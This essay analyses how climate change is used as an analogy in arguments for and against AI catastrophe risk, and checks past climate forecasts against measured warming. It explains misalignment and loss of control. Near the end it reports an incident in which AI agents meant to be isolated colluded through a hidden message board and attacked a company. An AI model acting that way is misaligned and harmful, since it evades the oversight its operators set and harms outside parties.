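# Climate Change as an Analogy for AI Risk: How Advocates and Skeptics Use It, and How to Judge It

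## The two arguments and what each must show

Climate change is a standard comparison in arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). People who warn of an AI catastrophe cite it as a scientific warning that the world ignored, while those who doubt them cite it as a source of apocalyptic predictions that failed. In his 2026 essay *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman tells fellow progressives who dismiss AI that "the deniers are us". The US political newsletter The Dossier made the reverse charge that year in *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom*, which describes fear of AI as "the climate template", with confidently predicted dates that pass uneventfully.

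Bregman makes an ignored-warning argument that climate scientists were right and the world ignored them, so people should heed warnings about AI now. The Dossier makes a false-alarm argument that predictions of climate apocalypse failed, so people should discount predictions of AI catastrophe. Each argument depends on two claims that a reader has to check separately.

### The arguments, premise by premise

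Written out, the ignored-warning argument runs as follows.

1. Climate scientists warned of serious harm and were right, and the people who could have acted ignored or denied the warning.
2. Today's warnings of catastrophe from AI resemble the climate scientists' warnings in the respects that made those warnings worth heeding.
3. Therefore people should heed the warnings about AI now.

The false-alarm argument has the same shape and the opposite conclusion.

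1. People predicted a climate apocalypse, and their predictions failed.
2. Today's predictions of catastrophe from AI resemble those predictions in the respects that made them fail.
3. Therefore people should discount predictions of catastrophe from AI.

In both arguments, line 1 is a premise about the history of climate change and line 2 is a premise that AI is similar. In *Argumentation Schemes for Argument from Analogy*, the philosopher Douglas Walton (2014) breaks this old form of argument into a premise about a source case (here climate), a premise that a target case (here AI) is similar, and a conclusion carried over from source to target. He also gives critics three questions to ask. Do the two cases differ in ways that undermine the similarity? Is the conclusion right in the source case? Does another similar case support a different conclusion?

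Either premise can fail alone. Even if climate scientists were right about everything and governments ignored them, the ignored-warning argument fails at its second premise if warnings about AI rest on much weaker evidence. Similarly, even if a list of failed forecasts about Arctic ice is accurate, it is not evidence about AI if those forecasts failed for reasons peculiar to ice. The false-alarm argument can also fail at its first premise, if the failed predictions turn out to be few or to come from people who were not reporting the science.

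An argument with a false premise doesn't support its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. AI could be very dangerous even if the climate comparison fails completely, and it could be harmless even if climate scientists were right about everything. So a critic who refutes one of the two arguments does nothing to establish the other.

The first line of the ignored-warning argument also combines two claims, that the scientists were right and that the world ignored them. Only the first bears on whether anyone should believe a warning, since people ignore false alarms too. The second can show how much harm delay does, and that public indifference is poor evidence that a danger is unreal.

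Both historical premises could be true, because they concern different claims. One is about what climate scientists calculated, and the other, in The Dossier's version, is about dated predictions of drowned cities and an ice-free Arctic. If both hold up, each side has a precedent in the climate record, and the dispute moves to the second line, which is whether warnings about AI are more like the scientists' calculations or the failed predictions. The answer may well differ from one warning to the next.

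### What makes a likeness count

Likenesses are easy to find, and many are irrelevant. The Stanford encyclopedia entry *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* includes two examples. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets orbit the sun as the Earth does, that they turn on an axis and that several have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think they might have inhabitants, but he had no account of how a moon or an axis would produce life. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, which observers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that the compound might share morphine's narcotic effects, and tests on animals and then on people showed that it did kill pain. Schaumann had fewer likenesses than Reid, but his were relevant to the conclusion, because the compound also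 resembled morphine in its chemical structure, which helps determine what a drug does in the body.

The philosopher Mary Hesse supplied the terms for this distinction. She called the likenesses between two cases horizontal relations, and the connections within one case, which are often causal, vertical relations. A likeness supports a conclusion when a vertical relation connects it to the point in dispute. Judging the ignored-warning argument therefore means asking what made climate scientists right and whether people who warn about AI have the same thing, while judging the false-alarm argument means asking why the failed predictions failed.

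Many popular comparisons skip this step. Isabel Dahlgren's *Is AI safety the new climate change?* lists several parallels: both debates centre on a point of no return, both have "doomers" who expect an apocalypse, and both problems may need political will more than new technology. The presence of doomers doesn't help show whether a warning is true, because a false warning can attract them as easily as a true one. The point of no return is a more useful parallel because it concerns how the harm would happen. But it helps only if researchers understand the AI threshold about as well as the climate ones, and Dahlgren names the poorer understanding of AI's effects as the most striking difference between the fields.

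The opposite mistake is to reject a comparison because the two things look nothing alike. *Similarity, precedent and argument from analogy* (Walton, 2010) discusses a lawsuit between two fans who both claimed a valuable baseball after a record home run in 2001. The law professors who advised the judge drew on old disputes about a hunted fox and a harpooned whale. A baseball is not much like a fox, but in each dispute one person was trying to take possession of something and another got in the way, and that was what mattered to ownership. By the same reasoning, the climate analogy does not fail just because carbon dioxide is a gas and AI is software. Walton also warns that a striking overall resemblance can lead people to ignore other relevant evidence, which is a risk with an example as familiar and politically charged as climate change.

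Each argument must also show how strong a conclusion the analogy supports, since an analogy never guarantees its conclusion. The Stanford entry distinguishes between analogies that make a claim somewhat more probable and those that show only that it deserves investigation. "Heed the warnings" can mean "look into them", which requires very little support, or "act as though they were true", which requires a great deal. "Discount the predictions" can likewise mean anything from slightly lowering a probability to refusing to look at the predictions at all. People on both sides tend to give enough support for the weaker reading and then claim the stronger one.

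### The claim about AI

The central warning is that people could lose control of highly capable AI systems, possibly leading to human extinction. The argument starts from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes two ways misalignment can arise. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. A system may also learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Loss of control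 is far more serious: one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Bengio and colleagues argue that this would require systems with the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity. At the extreme, loss of control becomes an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. Some find extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

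### The climate terms

The physical basis of the climate warning is the greenhouse effect. Sunlight warms the Earth's surface, which gives off heat. Nitrogen and oxygen, which make up most of the air, let that heat through, but carbon dioxide, water vapour, methane and some other gases absorb it and re-radiate it in all directions, including back down. Without this effect the Earth would be below freezing, and adding more of these gases warms it further. UCAR's *The Greenhouse Effect*, an explainer from a US atmospheric research organisation, puts carbon dioxide at about 270 parts per million in the mid-19th century and more than 400 since 2015. Any check of old climate forecasts uses two related quantities. Radiative forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by a factor such as added carbon dioxide, in watts per square metre. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from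 a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the international body that assesses climate science. Two United Nations agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set it up in 1988, and it has 195 member countries. According to its own fact sheet (IPCC, 2024), it does no research itself. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to assess the published literature, using defined terms for how certain each finding is, and thousands of other experts review their drafts. The reports do not prescribe policies. A reader can therefore test a claim that "climate scientists predicted" something by checking whether it is an IPCC finding. Statements in speeches, films or headlines are not IPCC findings, and neither are demands for particular policies.

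Most of the IPCC's numbers about the future are projections, which are outcomes calculated from stated assumptions, such as a path of future emissions. The glossary in the IPCC's *Annex I* uses this dependence on assumptions to distinguish projections from predictions. Suppose a model projects one degree of warming if emissions double and half a degree if they stay level. If emissions stay level and the temperature rises by half a degree, the model did well, but someone who quotes only the first figure can claim that it overestimated warming twofold. A fair test compares the actual warming with the projection whose assumptions came closest to what happened, or with a rerun of the model using the real emissions. A dated prediction claims that a named event will happen by a named time, so testing it only requires checking whether the event happened by then.

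Forecasters can also use conditions as an excuse, blaming an assumption after a forecast fails. Writing the assumptions down beforehand guards against this. The IPCC's 2021 report used five emission scenarios, from very low to very high. According to *What does the new IPCC report say about climate tipping points* (climatetippingpoints.info, 2021), policies at the time put the world between the medium and high scenarios, while the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, aimed for the low scenario or better.

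That aim is a policy target, a level that governments choose. People often confuse policy targets with tipping points. Reisinger, Cammarano and colleagues (2023), in *Annex I* to a later IPCC report, define a tipping point as a critical threshold beyond which a system reorganises, often abruptly or irreversibly. The threshold is a level, such as a certain amount of warming, not a date. The world can exceed a policy target for some decades and then return below it, which climate scientists call overshoot, but it may not be able to undo the effects of crossing a tipping point.

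The confusion produces many supposed failed predictions. Analysts work out how fast emissions must fall, and by what year, to meet a target. A campaigner or headline writer shortens this to "we have until" that year. When the year passes without catastrophe, the statement looks like a failed forecast of doom. But the analysts gave a deadline for meeting the target. If emissions have not fallen enough by then, governments have missed the deadline, and the physical forecast remains untested.

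Warnings about AI also come in both kinds. Bregman reports a prediction by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who gives a 60 percent chance that by 2028 AI will start building more powerful AI by itself. The account of loss of control in Bengio and colleagues is conditional and has no date, so it is closer in form to a projection, though without a calculated outcome.

### The order of the checks

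A reader assessing either argument can take the questions in this order, starting with those that can settle the matter and ending with those that need more judgement.

1. Which version is it? "AI risk" may mean extinction, lost jobs or simply the pace at which AI is improving. Bregman's deniers are mostly people who deny what AI can do, and The Dossier mostly tests forecasts of unemployment. Neither settles anything about extinction, and a history that fits one version may be useless for another.

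2. Is the climate history right? This means finding who made the claim, in what words, and whether it was a projection, a dated prediction or a deadline for a target. Records exist for most of it, so this check is usually the cheapest.

3. How alike are the cases, in the respects that matter? The main candidates are what researchers can measure, whether a tested model links the cause to the harm, how far experts agree, and how the industry behaves. The answers need not all point the same way.

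4. How much should the precedent count? Climate is one case. A reference class is the set of past cases to which a new case is assigned in order to estimate how it will turn out, and an advocate who picks a single member of that set has usually picked it for its ending. Direct evidence about AI, where there is any, can outweigh the precedent entirely.

5. What follows for action? A warning can deserve attention without justifying every remedy its supporters propose. Bregman is badly alarmed about AI and still rejects a moratorium, on the ground that development would move to other places, including autocracies. Someone who accepts the whole of the ignored-warning argument would still have to decide whether that is true.

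## Which comparison is being made, and by whom

The ignored-warning and false-alarm arguments are only two of the ways people compare AI with climate change. Some writers call AI skeptics deniers, while others say one scare has replaced another. Still others rank the two dangers, or complain that talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from the climate. These comparisons depend on different claims about climate change, so a fact that refutes one may not affect another.

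| Version | The claim | What has to be true of climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored warning | Climate scientists were right and the world ignored them, so people should heed warnings about AI. | The warnings were right, and ignoring them did harm. |
| Denial | People who dismiss the danger from AI are behaving as climate deniers did. | The deniers rejected strong evidence. |
| False alarm | Predictions of climate apocalypse failed, so people should discount predictions of AI catastrophe. | The predictions failed, for reasons that could apply elsewhere. |
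| Replacement | Alarm about AI has taken the place of fading alarm about the climate. | Alarm about the climate faded before alarm about AI grew. |
| Ranking | AI is a greater danger than climate change, or a more urgent one. | Its likely harm and timing can go on the same scale as AI's. |
| Distraction | Talk of AI catastrophe draws attention and resources away from climate change. | It would otherwise get that attention. |

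The comparison is at least a decade old. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) dates the computer scientist's first use of the phrase "AI risk denier" to a 2015 paper, and he had written about skepticism of such risks in 2014. The word "denialism" came up again in a 2019 dispute over a book by the psychologist Steven Pinker. In 2023 a well-known climate writer signed a public statement about extinction from AI and gave climate change as his reason.

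Most of the examples below date from 2026, many from the months after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic that September. According to the science writer Philip Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), Coxon posted that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, supported him and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years above 10 percent. Such a figure is called a p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster.

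### Ignored warnings

Bill McKibben wrote *The End of Nature*, an early popular book on climate change, in 1989. In 2023 he signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. His reason, quoted in the Dossier, was that given the failure to heed early climate warnings 35 years before, "it would be smart to actually think this one through".

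McKibben argues that ignoring an early warning did harm once, so people should look hard at the next one. He does not claim that the AI warnings must be right because the climate warnings were. His argument supports investigation, which is the weaker reading of "heed". The climate precedent alone doesn't justify the global priority he signed on to, which would take money and political effort away from other things.

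The Dossier criticizes McKibben for his signature, which it treats as a sign that he has added to his "catalog of apocalypses". But worrying about two things doesn't make a person wrong about either. The objection works only if McKibben's climate warnings proved wrong, and the essay doesn't test any of them.

The same lesson appears in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the magazine behind the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of how close humanity is to destroying itself. According to The Dossier, *Bulletin* writers have argued that the world's "collective failure to heed climate warnings" should guide the response to AI. In January 2026 the *Bulletin* moved the clock to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been, and listed AI among the threats, along with nuclear war and climate change.

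### Denial

People who accuse skeptics of denial are trying to explain why the skeptics doubt a warning. They can do this without giving any evidence that the warning is right.

Yampolskiy makes the comparison most systematically. He defines AI risk denial as "denial, dismissal, or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk", adapting language about climate denial and citing Wikipedia's article on it in a footnote. He argues that climate denial dangerously delayed government action and that denial about AI could do the same, with less room for error. Climate change resembles what he calls a soft takeoff, in which AI improves gradually. A hard takeoff, a very fast jump to superhuman AI, would be like temperatures rising 100 degrees in a week.

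He also classifies the skeptics. Some have no training in AI, and others are AI experts who have never studied AI safety. Some have money or careers at stake, and he compares them to tobacco and oil companies. He also borrows a distinction from the risk researcher Seth Baum between politicized skepticism, which is motivated by something other than understanding, and intellectual skepticism, which is motivated by a desire to find the truth.

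Yampolskiy's definition only works if there is a scientific consensus for the deniers to contradict. He finds one in "the AI Safety community, and beyond it", and cites open letters with thousands of signatures. But people tend to join that community because they already worry about AI, and he sets aside most other AI researchers as the wrong experts. He also reports that in 2009 an expert panel assembled by AAAI, a professional association for AI researchers, was skeptical overall about large-scale loss of control.

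He writes that dismissing the risks of existing systems is "pure denialism", but he then concedes that "skepticism" is the reasonable word for doubts about future superintelligent systems, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test a system that doesn't exist. This concession removes much of the charge, since the extinction warnings are mostly about those future systems, and by his own terms someone who doubted them in 2021 was a skeptic.

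Pinker objected to the label on similar grounds. His 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* dismissed the idea that AI threatens human existence, and Émile Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, attacked it in Salon as "denialism". Pinker replied in a letter that Why Evolution Is True published as *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). He called the word a rhetorical trick meant to gain force by association with "climate denialism". He wrote that climate change is real and that 97 percent of climate scientists accept it, whereas the AI threat was "completely hypothetical" and most AI researchers dismissed it.

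Pinker is right that a denier rejects something the evidence supports, so anyone using the label has to produce the evidence first. But his claim about AI researchers is less convincing now. In a 2023 survey cited in The Spectator Australia's *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026), the median researcher gave the worst outcomes a one in twenty chance, which means most did not dismiss the risk. Other complaints about the book don't depend on the climate comparison. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter* accuses him of cherry-picking data and misquoting sources, which readers can check against the originals.

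Bregman makes the charge on different evidence. He says climate deniers kept changing their position. First they said the climate wasn't warming, then that it was warming but humans weren't the cause, then that it wouldn't be so bad, and finally that it was China's fault and too expensive to fix. In his account, AI skeptics have retreated in the same way. They first called language models "stochastic parrots", a 2021 phrase from the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, meaning that the systems only imitate. Then they said the models could mimic but never reason, then that no serious business would use them, and then that the whole industry was a financial bubble.

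Bregman has the better argument on capability. He cites a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solutions to problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, which are not results you would expect from a technology about to "hit a wall". He also grants that the skeptics were right about biased training data, energy use and the flood of machine-written text. The sequence of retreats he describes is weaker evidence, because he assembles it from statements by different people in different years, and disagreement among skeptics can look like a change of position. Even a real retreat wouldn't show that the latest position is wrong.

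Bregman also uses "denial" for views that have little in common. A person can accept everything he says about AI's capabilities and still doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe. He extends the word to people who want a moratorium, calling their refusal to engage "the left's version of climate denial". Many people who want to stop AI are not denying the danger, because their reason for stopping it is that they think it is extremely dangerous, though they may be wrong about what a ban would achieve.

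### False alarms

The Dossier sees the same sequence of events in warnings about climate change and AI. Someone predicts imminent catastrophe, insists that only sweeping government action can prevent it, and keeps making the demand after the predicted date passes. Its main example is Senator Bernie Sanders, whose committee released a report warning that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million US jobs in a decade. Sanders has also called for a robot tax and a halt to new AI data centres.

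The newsletter cites labour-market data against this. The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre that has tracked AI's effect on jobs since ChatGPT appeared, found mostly stability across the economy. Research by Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022. These findings are evidence against the claim that AI has already put millions out of work, but they can't refute a forecast about the next ten years.

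The Dossier also calls the claim about jobs "testable right now", yet it calls the alarmists' prophecy unfalsifiable because they would count layoffs as proof of the danger and a lack of layoffs as proof that the warning worked. The same prediction can't be both testable and unfalsifiable. If some warnings about AI are testable and others are not, then a failed test of the first kind is little evidence about the second.

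Each side accuses the other of moving the goalposts. The complaint against advocates is that their dates pass while their demands remain, and Bregman's complaint against skeptics is that they change their story. Settling this means taking one named person's claim, with its wording and date, and checking whether that person later gave it up. Neither essay does much of this.

Some writers make the same argument using other scares. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the idea that AI threatens human existence "nonsense" and the latest in a series of panics. It cites a 1964 claim in the New Republic that the world had entered an age of famine, and warnings from the early 1970s that the Earth, which now has 8 billion people, could not sustain 4 billion. These forecasts about food and population may bear on how far to trust predictions of disaster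 in general, but they are not evidence about climate science and don't belong in a count of failed climate predictions.

The shortest version comes from Donald Trump. Oren Cass, a conservative policy writer, reports in *How to Worry About AI* (2026) that Trump has called predictions of AI doom, like predictions of climate doom, a "HOAX". Calling a prediction a hoax implies that someone knows it is false. This goes further than the false-alarm argument, since a run of failed forecasts would show only that the forecasters were wrong.

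### One scare in place of another

*AI Armageddon has replaced climate change hysteria*, a May 2026 column in The Spectator Australia, makes the replacement claim. The columnist was responding to *Chasing Utopia*, a documentary about the former Google executive Mo Gawdat that was billed as "the Inconvenient Truth of the digital age". The columnist argues that a new set of prophets appeared just as "the bottom has fallen out of the market for climate alarmism". In the columnist's view, educated elites always want a story of doom with capitalists as the villains, and "Big Tech" has now replaced "Big Oil" in that role. The columnist adds that these elites also like the remedy, because more regulation means more committees and more jobs for people like them.

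The dates don't fit well with the idea that alarm about AI has replaced alarm about climate change. Ball points out that warnings of human extinction from AI are years old, citing *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Cass, who also thinks that one alarm has replaced the other, takes his examples of intense climate alarm from 2015, when President Barack Obama told Congress that no challenge was a greater threat to future generations than climate change. So the warnings about AI began while alarm about the climate was still strong. Replacement may explain why more of the public started listening in 2026, but it can't explain why the warnings exist. The Star's *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026) makes only the claim about attention, that AI has "raced to the forefront of the global conversation".

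Explaining why people enjoy a warning can't show that the warning is false, but it does affect how much weight to give the amount of alarm. If commentators would have been predicting some catastrophe in 2026 whatever the facts, the number predicting this one is poor evidence, and a reader should look at their reasons instead. The columnist also has direct reasons, such as a belief that systems built on language models will never get beyond being very good at particular tasks. That belief would matter a great deal if true, but nothing about climate change helps to decide whether it is.

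If temperament explains some of the alarm, it presumably also explains some of the calm, and Cass suspects this of himself. He spent years arguing that one could accept the physical science of warming and still reject the reasoning that led from there to "Hell on Earth", and the AI debate now gives him déjà vu. He worries that his habits of mind lead him to reject any prediction of cataclysm, which "would serve me poorly if cataclysm were indeed imminent".

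### Which danger is greater

In September 2026 the same magazine, The Spectator Australia, carried the opposite view. Its columnist accepts that climate change is real and will cost trillions, and cites a World Health Organization estimate of 250,000 extra deaths a year, but writes that "it will not be the end of us". The columnist contrasts this with the probabilities that AI insiders give. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said there is a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, has used figures of 10 and 20 percent.

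The two dangers can be ranked without being alike, as long as there are comparable estimates of their harm. The ranking depends heavily on the probability of extinction. A 5 percent chance of losing 8 billion people is equivalent, on average, to 400 million deaths. An extra 250,000 deaths a year from climate change would total 25 million over a century. On those figures AI ranks far above climate change, and it would still rank higher at any chance of extinction above about 0.3 percent. This calculation leaves out a great deal, including every climate harm other than deaths and all the future generations that extinction would prevent. But it shows why quoting larger climate losses rarely changes the mind of someone with a high p(doom), and why that person's ranking doesn't persuade someone who puts the probability near zero.

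Such rankings often use numbers without their original definitions. The September column says that climatologists have never put the odds of human extinction by 2040 at one in four, implying that someone in AI has. But the column reports that Amodei gave a 25 percent chance of things going very badly, and he mentioned neither extinction nor 2040.

Margi Prideaux, an Australian writer on climate and community, found a similar problem in a 10 percent figure circulating that autumn. In *The Catastrophe We Prefer to Imagine* (2026), she explains that a 2025 study asked 272 AI experts about harms before 2030, and they gave many categories of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance of a "catastrophic outcome". The study defined that as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. Some reports turned this into a 10 percent chance of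 extinction. An older survey did ask about extinction, she notes, but it combined extinction with severe loss of human power and set either no time limit or a limit of a hundred years. Her correction is useful, though the popular claim may not have come from the 2025 study. In September, Hubinger had put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent.

Prideaux adds that the losses already attributed to climate change run to hundreds of billions of dollars. Climate change would count as a catastrophe that has already happened by the study's threshold. She finds it galling that people accept such a threshold for AI after decades of demanding more proof from climate scientists.

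Others rank the dangers by urgency. Hopkins (2026), in *We Know How to Stop Climate Change and Won't*, says that people who argue over which danger is bigger are "arguing about MAGNITUDE when the real difference is TIME". He calls AI the bigger priority because it is developing faster than laws and institutions, and because decisions in the next few years could affect how people handle everything else, including the climate. He also argues that the world knows how to stop climate change but lacks the will, while nobody knows how to make AI safe, and that political pressure can supply will but not knowledge. AI could rank first on urgency even if it were the smaller danger, as long as the chance to prevent it runs out sooner, so this ranking depends on a forecast of when that will happen.

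*Will AGI arrive before the worst climate tipping points?* tries to forecast which will come first. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work as well as people can. The post places the earliest dates for several climate tipping points on a timeline, which requires an extra assumption about future emissions. It suggests that people who work on climate should accept that AI is at least as dangerous as climate change and probably faster.

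### Distraction from the climate

Critics who call AI risk a distraction start from the idea that people have a limited capacity for worry. In an essay on doomsday scenarios, Pinker argues that climate change and nuclear war are "unmistakable" threats, and that adding exotic scenarios of tiny or unknown probability can only dilute the sense of urgency. He says people judge probability badly and may treat two disasters as equally likely because they can picture both equally well. This argument relies on the assumption that the risk from AI is small, and anyone who thinks AI is the likelier disaster could use the same reasoning to take climate change off the list.

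Prideaux describes neighbours in her rural community huddled over a meme about AI wiping out humanity, while floods in Nepal had already dropped out of the headlines. She objects that people are watching "a scarecrow while an inferno devours the field", though she does not call the AI risk imaginary ("it rolls my gut"). The September columnist in The Spectator Australia makes the opposite complaint. By the columnist's admittedly unscientific count, British media ran 156 articles about hosepipe bans on a weekend when they gave only a few paragraphs to a Russian drone that had chosen its own target in Ukraine. Both writers were looking at the same few months, but neither measured attention properly or showed that attention to one subject reduced attention to the other.

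Ball argues that AI gets so much attention because the industry has set the terms of the debate. In his account, it has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond ordinary understanding, and journalists assume that the people who make a technology must know best. The September columnist instead finds the industry's warnings alarming, because people selling a product have every reason to say something soothing and these people can't. Readers may therefore take a warning from inside the industry as advertising or as a confession, depending on what they already think of the industry.

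A different complaint is that building AI makes climate change itself worse. In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) expect AI to use 3 percent of the world's energy by 2030, with fossil fuels meeting most of the added demand. They also cite a United Nations report that warming could reach 2.8 degrees Celsius by the end of the century. Unlike the argument about attention, this one involves measurable quantities. It also doesn't depend on AI being harmless in other ways, so someone who fears extinction from AI could accept every figure and have a second reason to slow down.

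Hattiangadi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that p(doom), the risk of extinction, should be "minuscule", and their reasoning is weaker here. They argue that it is "highly uncertain" that AGI is near, because nobody has a precise plan for building it and progress could stall in hardware, data or basic concepts. But high uncertainty about whether something will happen soon is not a reason to put its probability close to zero. They would need evidence that progress will stall in one of these areas, and they argue only that it could.

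In an older exchange in this dispute, the economist Daron Acemoglu urged people to recognise the costs that AI was already imposing and to "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence". The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* with a parody in which someone argues that because climate change is already contributing to hurricanes and wildfires, nobody needs to worry about famine in 2100. A reader, Eugene Norman, objected in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* that future climate change is an acceleration of present climate change, whereas narrow AI (systems built for particular tasks) need not lead to superintelligence.

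Alexander is right that present harm is no argument against future harm, but Norman is also right that present warming is evidence of future warming in a way that a biased hiring program is not evidence of a machine takeover. This leaves open whether anything happening now is an early stage of the feared AI catastrophe, as present warming is an early stage of future warming.

In 2026 the leading candidate was a July incident involving OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to The Spectator Australia, about 1,200 of its AI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, set up a hidden message board, exchanged 70,000 messages and attacked Hugging Face, a real company. One investigator, Ajeya Cotra, considered this more than halfway to a full takeover. Hattiangadi and colleagues call it reward hacking, which means performing a task in a way the designers did not intend. They hold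 OpenAI fully responsible because it had trained the models to be persistent, removed many safeguards and left them running for weeks with too little supervision. They may be right about the blame, but a system that pursues its task in ways its developers did not intend is close to what researchers mean by misalignment, so the incident still counts as evidence.

### Accepting one danger and doubting the other

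The writers discussed here often don't view AI risk the way they view climate change, which suggests that alarm about AI isn't simply climate alarm with a new subject.

Pinker accepts the mainstream consensus on climate change on almost every point and recommends carbon pricing, nuclear power and carbon capture, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now*. Pinker has remained skeptical of AI risk through all the advances since that book. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), he responds to Alexander, who has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at between one in five and one in three. Alexander had challenged him to a debate for money, but Pinker declined, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth.

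Aaronson is gloomier than Pinker about the climate and also rejects his arguments about AI. Pinker thinks that sensible programmers would not build a destructive system. Aaronson replies that people invented nuclear weapons, for what seemed excellent reasons at the time, and that AI would be harder to contain because anyone can copy code. Yet he does not consider AI the most pressing problem, because he thinks more ordinary threats are much closer. The climate journalist Andy Revkin sounded more alarmed about AI in September 2026, when he told readers of his newsletter that whether their concern was climate change or politics, they needed to "dig in on this". All three writers take climate change seriously, but they hold different positions on AI.

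People who reject climate alarm also disagree among themselves. The Dossier dismisses both dangers. Cass, who has long argued against climate catastrophism, says that neither risk is a hoax and wants a pragmatic response to each. The climate-skeptic blog Watts Up With That? has published guest pieces with different views of AI risk. A post from October 2026 blamed much of the fear of extinction on a charity movement and called it "crazy" to fund a push for global governance of AI. In December, *Why Do Governments Hype the Risk of Climate Change* (2026) complained that governments play down the risk of AI.

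A handful of published writers can't show how often the two views go together in the population, but they do show that holding one doesn't require holding the other. That is enough to defeat an argument that only names someone's camp. McKibben's and Pinker's records on climate are both reasons to read what they say about AI, and the two disagree. The December guest piece at Watts Up With That? argues that national interests push governments away from the scientific assessments in both fields, "on climate towards alarm, on AI towards dismissal". Whether or not that is true of governments, the piece compares each position with the evidence in its own field, which is a better test than whether someone is equally worried about both. Someone who applied that test could consistently worry about one danger and be calm about the other.

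## How well climate predictions have turned out

Scientists have published projections of global temperature since 1970. For about as long, officials, campaigners and a few scientists have predicted disasters by specific dates. Enough time has passed to check both kinds of prediction. The ignored-warning argument depends on the temperature projections, and the false-alarm argument depends on the disaster predictions.

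### The 1979 estimate

In July 1979, nine scientists led by the meteorologist Jule Charney met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. The White House science office wanted an independent view of how far it could trust existing studies of carbon dioxide. *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (Charney, Arakawa et al., 1979) estimated climate sensitivity at about 3°C, with a probable error of 1.5°C either way. This range was wider than the 2 to 3.5°C from the more realistic computer models the panel reviewed. The panel also looked for a neglected effect that could reduce the warming to almost nothing, and found none.

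The panel also expected the oceans to absorb heat and delay the warming by decades, so there might be no clear sign of it until much more warming had become unavoidable. Verner Suomi, who chaired the board that oversaw the study, concluded in the foreword that a "wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late." The panel was much more cautious about regional climates, because the models of the time could not simulate them accurately.

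The World Economic Forum's *Scientists predicted climate change 40 years ago* (2019) compared the estimate with four decades of measurements. Carbon dioxide had risen by about 21 percent and the temperature by about 0.66°C. Each doubling of carbon dioxide adds roughly the same amount of warming, and a 21 percent rise is a little over a quarter of a doubling (the base-2 logarithm of 1.21 is 0.275). At 3°C per doubling, that gives 0.83°C of warming. At 2.5°C per doubling, it gives 0.69°C, which is close to the measured rise.

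The match is less exact than it looks, because the calculation leaves out methane and other greenhouse gases, which added warming, as well as the ocean delay and the cooling effect of air pollution, which held warming back. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that carbon dioxide causes almost no warming. Later estimates have stayed close to Charney's, and in 2021 the IPCC's best estimate was still 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C.

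The panel expected carbon dioxide to double by about 2030 if fossil fuel use kept growing by 4 percent a year. Growth of 2 percent would delay the doubling by 15 to 20 years, and constant use would delay it until well into the 22nd century. Fossil fuel use has grown much more slowly than 4 percent a year, and carbon dioxide will be far short of double in 2030. Quoting the date without the growth condition can therefore make the prediction look as if it failed.

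### Seventeen projections against the thermometer

The most systematic check is by Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020). They searched for papers from before the early 1990s that projected both future temperatures and the forcing behind them, and added the main projections from the first three IPCC reports. They compared the resulting 17 projections, published between 1970 and 2001, with temperatures measured from each one's publication until 2017, or until the projection ended. Scientists can adjust a model to match past temperatures, but these modellers could not have done so with temperatures that nobody had yet measured.

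Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with measured warming, meaning that the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. Four overestimated warming and three underestimated it.

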